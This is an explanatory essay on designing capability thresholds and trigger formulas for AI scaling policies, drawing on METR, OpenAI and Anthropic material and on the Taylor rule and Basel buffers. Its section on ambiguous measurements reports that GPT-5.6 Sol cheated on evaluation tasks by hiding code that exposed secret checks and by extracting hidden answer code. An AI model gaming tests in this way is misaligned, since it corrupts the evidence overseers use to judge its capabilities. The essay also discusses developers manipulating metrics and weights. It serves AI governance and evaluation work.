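In a human-uplift trial, researchers give people with little training a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, let a randomly chosen half of them use the model, and compare how many in each half succeed. Such a trial comes closest to measuring what Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons describes, but it takes a long time. Suppose 5 per cent of participants succeed without the model and 10 per cent succeed with it. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to detect that doubling reliably by the usual statistical standards, and a developer with two weeks left before a release cannot recruit and supervise 860 novices. It would have to rely on a trial of an earlier model or run a small trial that could detect only a very large effect.

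The speed-up of AI research is a suitable measure for only one kind of threshold, but for that kind it is close to the harm itself. The easiest way to measure it is to ask staff how much faster they work. The AI safety group Redwood Research criticised Anthropic's staff survey about its model Mythos in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and asked the company to publish basic details, such as the question and how long people spent answering it. Without these details, a reported fourfold gain could mean many things.

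METR has instead tried an experiment to measure what it calls the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent would achieve more. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR based the experiment on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1 per cent of extra speed. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent. The estimated horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

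METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and one contest is a small part of AI research. But the experiment has a big advantage over watching a company's overall rate of progress. A developer could run it on a new model before release, whereas a doubling in the rate of progress becomes visible only once much of the progress has happened.

### Pretraining loss and Pachocki's proposal

Developers usually train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, across a huge body of text. The second stage is mostly reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as its developer wants. Pretraining loss measures only the result of the first stage.

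Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every token in the test text and average the results:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i .$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. $L$ is the log-perplexity, also called the loss, and perplexity itself is $e^L$. A lower value of either means better prediction. If a model gave "really", "like" and "chocolate" probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 (invented numbers), the three terms would be 2.30, 0.69 and 1.61, and the log-perplexity would be 1.54. $e^{-L}$ is the typical probability the model gave to the right token, about 21 per cent in this example.

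On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reporting its models' log-perplexity on a sample of the company's own code held out of their training. He matched log-perplexity values with abilities as follows; the middle column converts his figures into probabilities.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
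|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | 47% | An OpenAI model that began to solve open mathematics problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Further transformative abilities, which he cannot identify |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and everything afterwards mostly draws them out. Tests of particular skills go out of date, since it would make little sense to give GPT-2 a modern exam, but he expects pretraining progress to remain informative. He also worries that AI systems could find ways to improve pretraining. After watching a model resolve one mathematical question after another, he thinks a similar rush of results in pretraining research is conceivable as soon as 2027, and he doubts that work on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

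Pachocki therefore proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The promise would include a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. This has the if-then structure of a scaling policy, but the condition for going further is a research result instead of safeguards. He did not name a first limit or, as PYMNTS noted, set a date for one. He expects surprises in the window of 0.68 to 0.70, which is a natural place to look for a limit, but he did not propose it as one.

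Developers may not have long to choose. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate but less than five months at the later one. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation.

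### What a limit on loss would miss

Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses. One is that companies' numbers are hard to compare because they train on different data and test on different text. The numbers also depend on how a model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 0.25, for a loss of 1.39. Another splits the word into two tokens, gives the first a probability of 0.25 and is then certain of the second. It predicts the word equally well, but its average loss per token is 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes would remove this difference, but not the differences in training data.

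Microsoft's head of AI raised the same objection, according to PYMNTS. Microsoft could still report a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, because OpenAI let it use the same test text and the model divides text into tokens in the same way. It therefore seems that companies can solve the problem if they want to.

A second weakness is that nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach. It must be above zero, because some of any text is unpredictable even for a perfect model. A model that improved from 0.70 to 0.65 would have removed half of its avoidable error if the floor were 0.60, but only an eighth if it were 0.30. Equal drops in loss may therefore reflect very different gains in ability, and Pachocki expects small drops to matter more as models approach the floor.

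He also concedes that loss does not correspond to any task people care about, which is its most serious weakness as a basis for setting a threshold. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. The pattern was noticed only afterwards, in one company's models, so it supports the guess that something important will happen near 0.70 much better than it supports any claim about what that will be. PYMNTS reports a different complaint from Google DeepMind researchers, that a low score does not prove a model accurate. That matters less here, since a model can be dangerous without being reliably truthful.

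The remaining weakness is that loss leaves out advances after pretraining. Letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do but does not lower its loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, discussed this limitation in his 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's loss curve, which also falls over time. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he pointed out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. He argued that a complete system for pacing AI development would have to compensate for the drawbacks of basing a limit on loss.

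Loss can change little while capability rises sharply, as it did before 2026. On the line that Cotra and colleagues fitted, OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.05 between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Over the same period, METR's task length rose from 4 minutes to 3 hours, a factor of 45. Pachocki could reply that the later training drew out abilities that pretraining had already created, and his account of GPT-4 fits that reading. If so, a limit on loss caps the abilities a model contains but not how well developers learn to draw them out, so the danger can keep growing for years at the same measured loss.

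Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, take this worry further and find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap. They also note that a company could make its loss look worse on purpose. A model that never produces the letter Z may be extremely capable, but it assigns zero probability to test text containing that letter, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so is its loss. Auditors would catch that trick, but perhaps not subtler ones.

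Larsen and colleagues also worry about overhang, which is progress a company has made but is not yet using. Under a cap on loss, researchers would keep discovering better algorithms. If the company later broke the limit, or the industry relaxed it, models could jump most of the way back to the old trend. Another company could also steal the unused discoveries before then. They would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms as well.

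They still support Pachocki's proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki does not say who that would be. They support it partly because they think AI development should slow down now, so they care little that loss isn't tied to any particular danger or that its floor is unknown. Both problems matter to someone who wants development to continue until a specific danger is near. For that purpose, loss works best as a signal to stop and test, with other indicators used to decide whether the model has crossed a threshold.

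There is a fairly good case for using pretraining loss this way instead of compute. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, proposed studying the sudden appearance of new abilities by pretraining loss instead of model size or compute, partly because smaller models can also perform well on the relevant tasks. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data. A developer also knows the loss before later training begins, and so can act before employees start using the finished model.

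### From a tolerated risk to a line

Loss is easy to measure, but measuring it doesn't settle what it means for safety. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung instead work back from the harm. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Developers have mostly defined such thresholds by what models can do. Koessler and colleagues found it unclear whether these thresholds keep the risk acceptable, because nobody had said what level of risk is acceptable.

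The method has three steps. The first is to set a risk threshold, a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, the chance that criminals use an AI model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Analysts then build a risk model, a map of the steps that lead from the AI model's abilities to that harm. Finally, they use the risk model to work out the capability threshold, which is the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

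Other industries set such limits in numbers. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Most industries compare their risk estimates directly with the limit. American nuclear regulators instead use their limits to work out which safety measures a plant needs, which is closer to what Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI.

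An invented case shows how the steps fit together. A developer decides to tolerate 0.01 extra cyberattacks a year, or one in a century, that cause more than a billion dollars of damage because of its model. It estimates that $N=20$ groups a year would try to use the model for an attack on that scale, that a fraction $a=0.1$ of them would get past the safeguards, and that a fraction $d=0.05$ of successful break-ins would do that much damage. If the model raises a group's chance of breaking in by $s$, the expected number of extra attacks each year is

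$$R=N\,a\,s\,d .$$

Setting $R$ to the tolerated 0.01 and solving for $s$ gives

$$s^*=\frac{0.01}{20\times0.1\times0.05}=0.10 .$$

A model therefore reaches the capability threshold when it raises an attacker's chance of breaking in by 10 percentage points. This threshold holds only for these safeguards. If only 1 group in 100 got past them, $s^*$ would be 1, and no model could exceed the tolerated risk through this route. This is why a scaling policy has to pair each capability threshold with particular safeguards.

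The developer still cannot observe $s$, so it must link the threshold to an indicator it can measure. Suppose it tests models on simulated attacks and believes that every point of score above 50 per cent adds one percentage point to a real attacker's chance of success. The line is then a score of 60 per cent. Pretraining loss cannot be linked to the threshold in this way, because nobody can estimate how much a fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would help an attacker.

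### How uncertainty moves the line

All the numbers in that chain are guesses. Suppose the developer is 90 per cent confident that each of its three estimates, $N$, $a$ and $d$, is right to within a factor of two, which would be optimistic for real estimates. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and a result based on $k$ such estimates could be wrong by a factor of up to $2^{\sqrt{k}}$ at the same level of confidence. If the errors all push the result in the same direction, the factor is $2^k$.

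| Estimates treated as uncertain | $s^*$ if errors are independent | $s^*$ if errors all lean one way | Line on the test, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 60 |
| Number of groups | 5% to 20% | 5% to 20% | 55 to 70 |
| Also safeguards | 3.8% to 27% | 2.5% to 40% | 54 to 77 |
| Also damage | 3.0% to 33% | 1.3% to 80% | 53 to 83 |

With all three uncertain, the developer could defend a line anywhere from 53 to 83. Research that completely settled one of the three would narrow the range only to between 54 and 77. The link between test scores and real attacks is also uncertain. If the model's help begins to matter at a score between 45 and 55, instead of exactly 50, the range could widen to between 48 and 88.

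Uncertainty in the estimates also lowers the best single line. Doubling the estimated number of groups adds more risk than halving it removes, so the average risk is higher than the risk calculated from the central estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on each estimate, the average of $N\,a\,d$ is about 0.13 instead of 0.10. That lowers $s^*$ to 7.7 per cent and the line to just under 58, before the developer adds any safety margin.

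Koessler and colleagues conclude that AI risk estimates are still too unreliable to determine decisions. They would have companies set capability thresholds based partly on a tolerated level of risk, then decide mainly by those thresholds. Choosing the tolerated level involves value judgements, such as how to weigh harms against benefits and how much weight to give the cost of safety measures. They think regulators can make these choices most legitimately, but they encourage companies to start experimenting.

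Even a very uncertain chain is useful, because an outsider can dispute a particular link. An expert on criminal groups may know that 20 is far too low without knowing anything about AI. But Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. A chain gives them several places to do so. If the invented developer lowered each of its three estimates by a fifth, no single change would look unreasonable, but together they would nearly double $s^*$ and raise the line from 60 to almost 70. A developer that uses this method should therefore publish its estimates before it has test results for the model they apply to.

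## Writing the formula and its coefficients

A developer with one indicator and one threshold already has a trigger rule. If it uses several indicators, it also needs a formula to combine them, and if the response can vary in strength, the formula must set that strength too. Two short formulas from outside AI are useful models. One gives a suggested interest rate for a central bank, and the other gives a suggested amount of extra capital for a country's banks to hold. Officials may depart from both.

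### The Taylor rule

Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the US Federal Reserve controls:

$$r=2+p+0.5\,(p-2)+0.5\,y .$$

Here $p$ is inflation over the past year and $y$ is the output gap, the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds its trend. If inflation is 4 per cent and the output gap is 1 per cent, the rate is $2+4+1+0.5$, or 7.5 per cent. When inflation is at its target of 2 per cent and output is on trend, the rate is 4 per cent.

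Inflation appears twice in the formula, so a one-point rise in inflation raises the interest rate by 1.5 points. Borrowing therefore becomes more expensive even after allowing for inflation, which slows the economy. If the total coefficient on inflation were below 1, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms when inflation rose.

Taylor chose the two coefficients of 0.5 rather than calculating them. He drew on a comparison of nine economic models, which suggested that central banks do better by responding to prices and output than to exchange rates or the money supply, but the results differed on how strong the response should be. His own simulations showed that output should get some weight, but not whether it should get more or less than prices. He gave prices and output the same weight and used round numbers, which he said made for easy discussion. The formula still matched the Fed's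 decisions from 1987 to 1992 closely, except after the stock-market crash of 1987.

Taylor thought that officials could not and should not follow the formula mechanically. He suggested that staff include its result in the briefing papers for each meeting, perhaps alongside results from versions with other coefficients. One of his examples is the oil shock of 1990. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the price of oil rose from $21 a barrel to a peak of $46 in under three months. This pushed up inflation, so the formula would have given a higher interest rate. But the price of oil for delivery in December 1991 rose by only about $4, which suggested that the shock would pass. Taylor concluded that raising rates to counteract it would have been a mistake.

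A formula also needs accurate inputs. *Beyond the Taylor Rule* (Nakamura, Riblier and Steinsson, 2025) points out that the Taylor rule fits American interest rates from 1966 to 1979 well, using the figures officials had at the time. Yet many economists consider monetary policy in those years the worst since the Great Depression. Officials had overestimated how much the economy could produce, so the output gap looked lower than it was. An AI developer whose testers put too little effort into elicitation would have the same problem, however good its formula's coefficients were.

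### The Basel buffer guide

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) has a formula for the extra capital that banks should build up during a credit boom, so that they can keep lending when the boom ends. Its only indicator is the credit gap. To calculate it, officials divide the total credit owed by households and firms by the country's GDP, express this as a percentage, and subtract its long-term trend. If the gap $g$ is between 2 and 10 points, the suggested buffer is

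$$b=2.5\times\frac{g-2}{10-2}$$

per cent of the banks' assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Below 2 points the buffer is zero, and above 10 it stays at 2.5 per cent. A gap of 6 is halfway between the two lines, so it gives a buffer of 1.25 per cent.

Unlike Taylor, the committee could base its numbers on past crises. It wanted the lower line low enough that the gap would cross it two or three years before a crisis, but high enough that banks would need no extra capital in normal times. The early warning was needed because banks get up to a year to raise the capital. The upper line had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before a major crisis. The committee compared possible lines with the record of 24 banking crises and found that 2 and 10 gave a robust balance between misses and false alarms. In Britain, for example, the gap passed 2 in the third quarter of 2004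 and reached 10 in the third quarter of 2006, a year before the crisis there began.

Germany's crisis began at the same time, but its credit gap had averaged about −11 over the previous year, so the formula would have suggested no buffer. The committee attributed the German crisis to exposures abroad, which a measure of domestic credit cannot detect. Partly because of such cases, national authorities may set a different buffer if they explain it publicly. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026) still tells them to calculate the gap but not to rely on it mechanically.

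The committee also considered property prices, share prices, bank profits and the interest rates that risky borrowers pay, but did not add them to the formula. Property and share prices, for instance, tended to fall back towards their trends well before a crisis, and would have led authorities to release the buffer too early. Officials can still consider such measures when deciding whether to follow the formula. A developer could likewise put its best indicator in the formula and the rest in the file that officials read before they decide.

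### Any, all or a weighted sum

Often no single indicator is good enough. The developer can then write a rule that fires when any of its indicators crosses a threshold, when all of them do, or when a weighted sum of them does. The choice affects how often the rule gives false alarms and how often it misses dangerous models. As an invented example, suppose a developer has three indicators with independent errors, each of which gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of harmless models and misses 20 per cent of dangerous ones.

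| The rule fires when | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three crosses its line | 14% | 1% |
| At least two cross | 0.7% | 10% |
| All three cross | 0.01% | 49% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If the testers had only a week for elicitation, all three scores are probably too low, and an any-of rule could miss nearly as often as a rule with one indicator.

An any-of rule makes sense when each indicator tracks a separate route to harm. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if it is bad at hacking, so averaging the two abilities would be a mistake. An all-of rule makes sense when the harm requires several conditions together. Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, for example, requires both a doubled rate of progress and a plausible link to automation. A weighted sum is best when the indicators are imperfect measurements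 of the same ability, because some of their errors cancel.

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic used an any-of rule. A model needed stronger safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. For the second condition, Anthropic planned to give the model ten tries at each of a set of tasks. The model would pass a task if it succeeded at least once, and it would reach the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks.

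This way of counting made the 50 per cent threshold much stricter than it sounds. Anthropic listed five tasks as placeholders, so a model needed to pass three. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on every try would pass each task with probability $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65 per cent, and would reach the threshold about 77 per cent of the time. If Anthropic had averaged the success rates instead, the same model would have scored about 10 per cent. Anthropic counted this way because it expected someone could easily improve a model that succeeds one time in ten.

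### An invented trigger for AI research

Suppose the invented developer with 200 backlog tasks wants to know when its models can do a large part of its research. It uses three indicators: the share of the tasks a model completes, the length of task the model can finish, and its staff's estimate of how much more work they get done with the model. It converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the results. The rule is triggered when the total reaches 0.60.

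| Indicator | Scale | New model | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | Share of the 200 tasks | 0.6 (120 tasks) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Task length | 0 at 1 hour, 1 at 160 hours, logarithmic | 0.7 (35 hours) | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Staff estimate | 0 for no gain, 1 for twice the output | 0.4 (40% more) | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Score** | | | **0.59** | **0.63** |
| **Finding** | | | **Not reached** | **Reached** |

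With the first set of weights, the score is $0.30+0.21+0.08=0.59$, and the developer can release the model. With the second set, it is $0.24+0.35+0.04=0.63$, and the developer has to wait for stronger safeguards. Honest people could defend either set. The first gives most weight to the company's own work, which is closest to what the developer wants to know. The second gives more weight to task length, which is easier to compare across models, and less to a staff survey, where enthusiasm can sway the answers.

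Anyone who has seen the three values can work out which weights give which finding. Write $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ for the weights, in the order of the table. They add up to 1, so the condition $0.6w_1+0.7w_2+0.4w_3\ge0.6$ reduces to

$$w_2\ge 2w_3 .$$

The rule triggers exactly when task length has at least twice the weight of the staff estimate. A manager who wants the release only has to argue that staff know the model best and that their estimate deserves a bit more weight. This argument would sound reasonable and wouldn't require anyone to falsify a test result.

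The developer therefore has to fix the weights before anyone knows the results. The week before testing is probably too late, because a new model usually has much the same strengths and weaknesses as the previous one, so the people who built it will have a good idea of how it will score. It would be safer to fix the weights before training starts and to have people who aren't involved in the release decision choose them.

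The scales need the same protection as the weights, and a policy should publish both, because the scales matter just as much. A task length of 35 hours gets 0.7 only because the developer chose a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling counts equally. On an ordinary scale with the same ends, it would get 0.21, and the first set of weights would give an overall score of 0.44. If the developer kept the logarithmic scale but ended it at 100 hours instead of 160, the overall score would be 0.61 and the rule would fire.

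The list of tasks also has to stay the same. The Basel Committee warns that the credit gap can rise because GDP has fallen, without any boom in lending. Likewise, the share of completed tasks would rise if engineers removed the hardest ones from the backlog, and it would fall if they handed the easy ones to the model and replaced them with harder ones. The developer should choose its 200 tasks once and keep them secret from the teams that train the models.

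### Where the weights come from

In principle, the best source for the weights is a risk model, because an indicator's weight should reflect how much the expected harm grows when the indicator rises. But risk models rarely produce a weighted sum. Suppose an AI model does a fraction $f$ of all research work instantly, and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes $1/(1-f)$ times as fast. Raising $f$ from 50 to 60 per cent increases the speed from 2 times to 2.5 times, while raising it from 80 to 90 per cent increases the speed from 5 times to 10, so no single weight can be right for both steps. A developer that trusts its risk model should use the model's equation instead of a weighted sum. Without that trust, it can hardly use the model to justify precise weights.

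Fitting the weights to past models looks more objective but risks overfitting, which means choosing coefficients that match the accidents of a small sample. The Basel Committee did something similar with its two lines, but it had 24 crises to learn from, whereas AI developers have almost no known threshold crossings. Nakamura and colleagues warn about overfitting even for the Taylor rule. Economists can make the rule match past interest rates better by re-estimating its coefficients and choosing among measures of inflation and output, but the data usually cover only about half a dozen business cycles, and nobody knows whether the revised rule would fit the next one.

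Experts can choose the weights by judgement, as Taylor more or less did. They are more likely to agree on which indicators matter, and in which direction, than on exact numbers. If five experts propose different weights, the developer could average them, but it should also calculate the score under each set, because the disagreement does not matter if every set gives the same finding. Wieland (2025) made this kind of comparison for interest rates in *John Taylor and Taylor Rules in Policy* and found that a range of Taylor rules all signalled a need for higher rates from 2021. Cochrane, Taylor and Wieland recommend a related test for the formula itself, which is that a good simple rule should work fairly well in several different models of the economy.

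Equal weights are the easiest to defend, because nobody can accuse the drafters of tuning them. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that simple weights like these often predict about as well as carefully fitted ones, as long as each indicator counts in the right direction. The main reason is that indicators of the same ability tend to rise together, so a model that does well under one set of weights usually does well under another. If the invented developer's three indicators vary equally and each pair has a correlation of 0.5, scores under its first set of weights correlate at 0.98 with scores under equal weights.

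That result is less reassuring for a trigger than for a prediction. The developer's first and second sets of weights also have a correlation of 0.98 with each other, so they would rank a long series of models almost identically, but they give opposite findings for this one. University admissions officers can tolerate small differences in score because they have many applicants and a few mistakes at the margin even out, whereas a developer is judging one model against one threshold. Equal weights would give the new model 0.57 and allow the release, but that is weak evidence that the release is safe.

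Little is known about the right weights, so a developer should probably start with equal ones and change them only for a reason it can write down in advance. Distrust of the staff survey, for example, would be a good reason to lower its weight. Drafters should be suspicious of any weight given to two decimal places, because they are unlikely to know enough to justify that precision.

### When a sum hides an extreme value

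A weighted sum lets a low value offset a high one. Suppose the invented developer's next model can finish, on its own, projects that take a skilled person a month, giving it a task length of 1.0. It completes only 40 per cent of the backlog tasks, because many depend on internal software that is new to it. Staff have barely tried it and put its value at 0.2. With the first set of weights, the score is $0.20+0.30+0.04=0.54$, so the rule does not fire despite the model's high task length.

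Each indicator can contribute at most its weight, so an indicator with a weight below 0.60 cannot trigger the rule if the others are zero. The developer may have wanted this for the staff survey, but probably not for the other two indicators.

The simplest remedy is to give each trustworthy indicator its own, higher cutoff. The rule would then fire if the weighted score reached 0.60 or if either tasks completed or task length reached 0.90. The weighted score averages out noise, while the separate cutoffs catch a single alarming result. Each added cutoff also brings some false alarms, so it should be set well above the values that ordinary noise could produce. The staff survey should not have its own cutoff, because excitement after a product launch could then stop a release.

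Indicators near the top of their scale cause a related problem. Once models complete all 200 tasks, that indicator adds a constant 0.5 to every score, and the other two indicators need to average only about 0.2 for the rule to fire. That may be the right outcome if the tasks represent research, but if they have become too easy, the developer has in effect lowered its threshold without deciding to. The policy should state what happens when a test saturates, for example that the developer must replace it before the next training run.

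### One line or a graded response

The invented trigger has a single threshold, so a difference of 0.01 can decide whether a product is released, and people have a strong reason to argue over differences that small. The Basel formula raises the capital requirement gradually, adding about 0.3 percentage points for each extra point of credit gap between 2 and 10. If the committee had set a single threshold at 6, with no buffer below it and the full 2.5 per cent above, a tiny revision of the GDP figures could have changed the requirement from nothing to the maximum.

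AI developers can scale some of their responses to the score, such as how many customers get a model, how often it is tested, or which employees can use it. Suppose the invented developer gives all customers access at a score of 0.50, none at 0.70, and a proportionate share in between. It would release the model to 55 per cent of customers at 0.59 and to 35 per cent at 0.63. Between 0.50 and 0.70, the choice of weights would still affect how many customers get the model, but it wouldn't decide whether the model is released at all.

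The strength of the response also needs a coefficient. In the Taylor rule, interest rates have to rise by more than inflation to restrain it. Safeguards likewise have to grow faster than the danger, or a graded response that looks cautious can let the risk rise at every step. If a rise in score from 0.50 to 0.55 doubled the harm that each customer could do, the graded rule would cut access by only a quarter, and total expected harm would still rise by half.

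A graded response does not work for some dangers. If a single misuse could kill thousands of people, giving the model to 55 per cent of customers is hardly safer than giving it to all of them, because an attacker needs only one account. A halt to training is also hard to do partially. In these cases the developer needs a single threshold, but could grade its response below it, for example by testing more often and starting work on safeguards earlier, so that teams are ready if the model crosses the threshold.

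An AI developer should normally tighten safeguards as soon as the rule is triggered and relax them only after a waiting period, because a mistaken release is harder to undo than an unnecessary delay. The Basel rules use the opposite timing. Authorities announce an increase in the buffer up to a year ahead, to give banks time to raise capital, but a reduction takes effect immediately, because banks need the money in a crisis.

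### Testing intervals

A formula must also specify how often to test. A model can pass well beyond a threshold between two tests, so early policies tied the interval to effective compute. In 2023, Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the computing power a developer would have needed to train the model without any improvement in techniques. It committed to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. OpenAI's early framework set the interval at a twofold increase.

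Anthropic chose its fourfold testing interval together with a safety margin. It aimed to design tests that would trigger while a model was still a factor of 6 in effective compute below the level of concern. In the worst case, a model narrowly avoids triggering one test and grows fourfold before the next. It then has at most two-thirds ($4/6$) of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous, so the developer still has time to stop. An eightfold interval would have been too long for this margin.

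If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's illustration of a baseline year, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months and a twofold increase just under four, so the three-month limit would usually come first. These intervals are less precise than they look because effective compute is an estimate, which Anthropic planned to track through measures such as a model's loss on test text. An outsider would have found it hard to check whether a model's effective compute had grown by a factor of 3.8 or 4.2.

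The evaluation schedule was easier to check. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) reports that in the first year Anthropic completed one set of evaluations three days late. The company had also been unclear about where to record changes to its placeholder tests, and had run some evaluations without standard techniques that might have drawn out slightly better performance. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and said it had used the three extra days to improve the tests. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of whether it was following them.

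The delay was harmless, because at ninefold growth a year three days add less than 2 per cent to effective compute, which is tiny next to a margin of 6. But a small overrun is a poor reason to loosen the whole policy. Anthropic could have kept its interval and allowed two weeks' grace, in which effective compute would have grown by about 9 per cent. The weak elicitation was the more serious lapse, and more flexible dates would not fix it.

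Anthropic's policy has since moved towards regular reporting. Version 3.0 introduced risk reports every three to six months, according to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. Anyone can check a publication date, so this schedule is easier to enforce than an interval in effective compute. But a fixed schedule allows more growth between tests when AI progress speeds up. At the baseline rate, effective compute grows threefold in six months. If the rate of progress doubled, as Anthropic's threshold for AI research describes, effective compute would grow ninefold in that time and exceed the old margin of 6. A developer that tested only on this schedule could miss the acceleration it was looking for, so it should also set a limit on growth between tests and test again when it reaches that limit or the scheduled date, whichever comes first.

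## Deciding when the measurements are ambiguous

A trigger rule needs a number, and one test can produce several. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it calculated three task lengths: 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and more than 270 hours. All three came from the same runs and differed in how METR scored the tasks on which the model had cheated. Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a task length of 40 hours or more. METR's usual scoring, which gave 11.3 hours, would have let the release go ahead, while either alternative would have held it up.

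### How one test gave three answers

METR has timed skilled people on over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. Write $t$ for that time. In simplified form, the curve is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

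where $\beta$ sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the task length at which it is one half. METR reports $h$. A strong model succeeds at nearly all the short tasks, so its value of $h$ depends mostly on the few long ones.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In its intermediate submissions for one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code that revealed information about the task's secret checks. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

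| Treatment of cheated attempts | Task length | 95% interval | Finding at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Not reached |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Reached |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given | Reached |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. Counting a cheated task as a failure assumes the model could not have done it honestly, and counting it as a success assumes it could. METR can avoid both assumptions by leaving those attempts out, but it then has no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the interval stretches past 11,000 hours.

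Whether a result obtained by cheating should count toward a threshold depends on the danger the threshold covers. A model that copies a hidden answer has shown little ability to do research, so the result should not count toward a threshold for AI research. But if the threshold is for cyberattacks, a model that breaks into the testing software has demonstrated some of the dangerous skill.

METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that the model was not far beyond its strongest competitors and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That judgement was sensible, but an automatic rule would not allow it, and the other test scores came from OpenAI, the company being assessed.

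A developer with its own engineers can repair the bug, explicitly forbid the trick and rerun the affected tasks rather than choose among three flawed scores. The policy should require this. It should also specify in advance which scoring method applies if time runs out, because a scoring method chosen in the week before a release is as easy to manipulate as a choice of weights.

### Other reasons to doubt a result

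Long tasks are scarce because someone has to write them and pay experts to spend days on them. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed two of three research tasks that would each take an expert over 40 hours, and infers that its task length probably exceeds 40 hours. But completing two of three tasks is compatible with a true success rate between 9 and 99 per cent. A model that could do only a quarter of such tasks would complete at least two of the three about one time in six.

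Repeating a task adds less evidence than running a new one. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of the rest, six runs of one task carry about as much information as 1.4 runs on separate tasks. A developer that reports 600 runs, six on each of 100 tasks, may therefore have only about as much evidence as 140 runs on separate tasks would provide.

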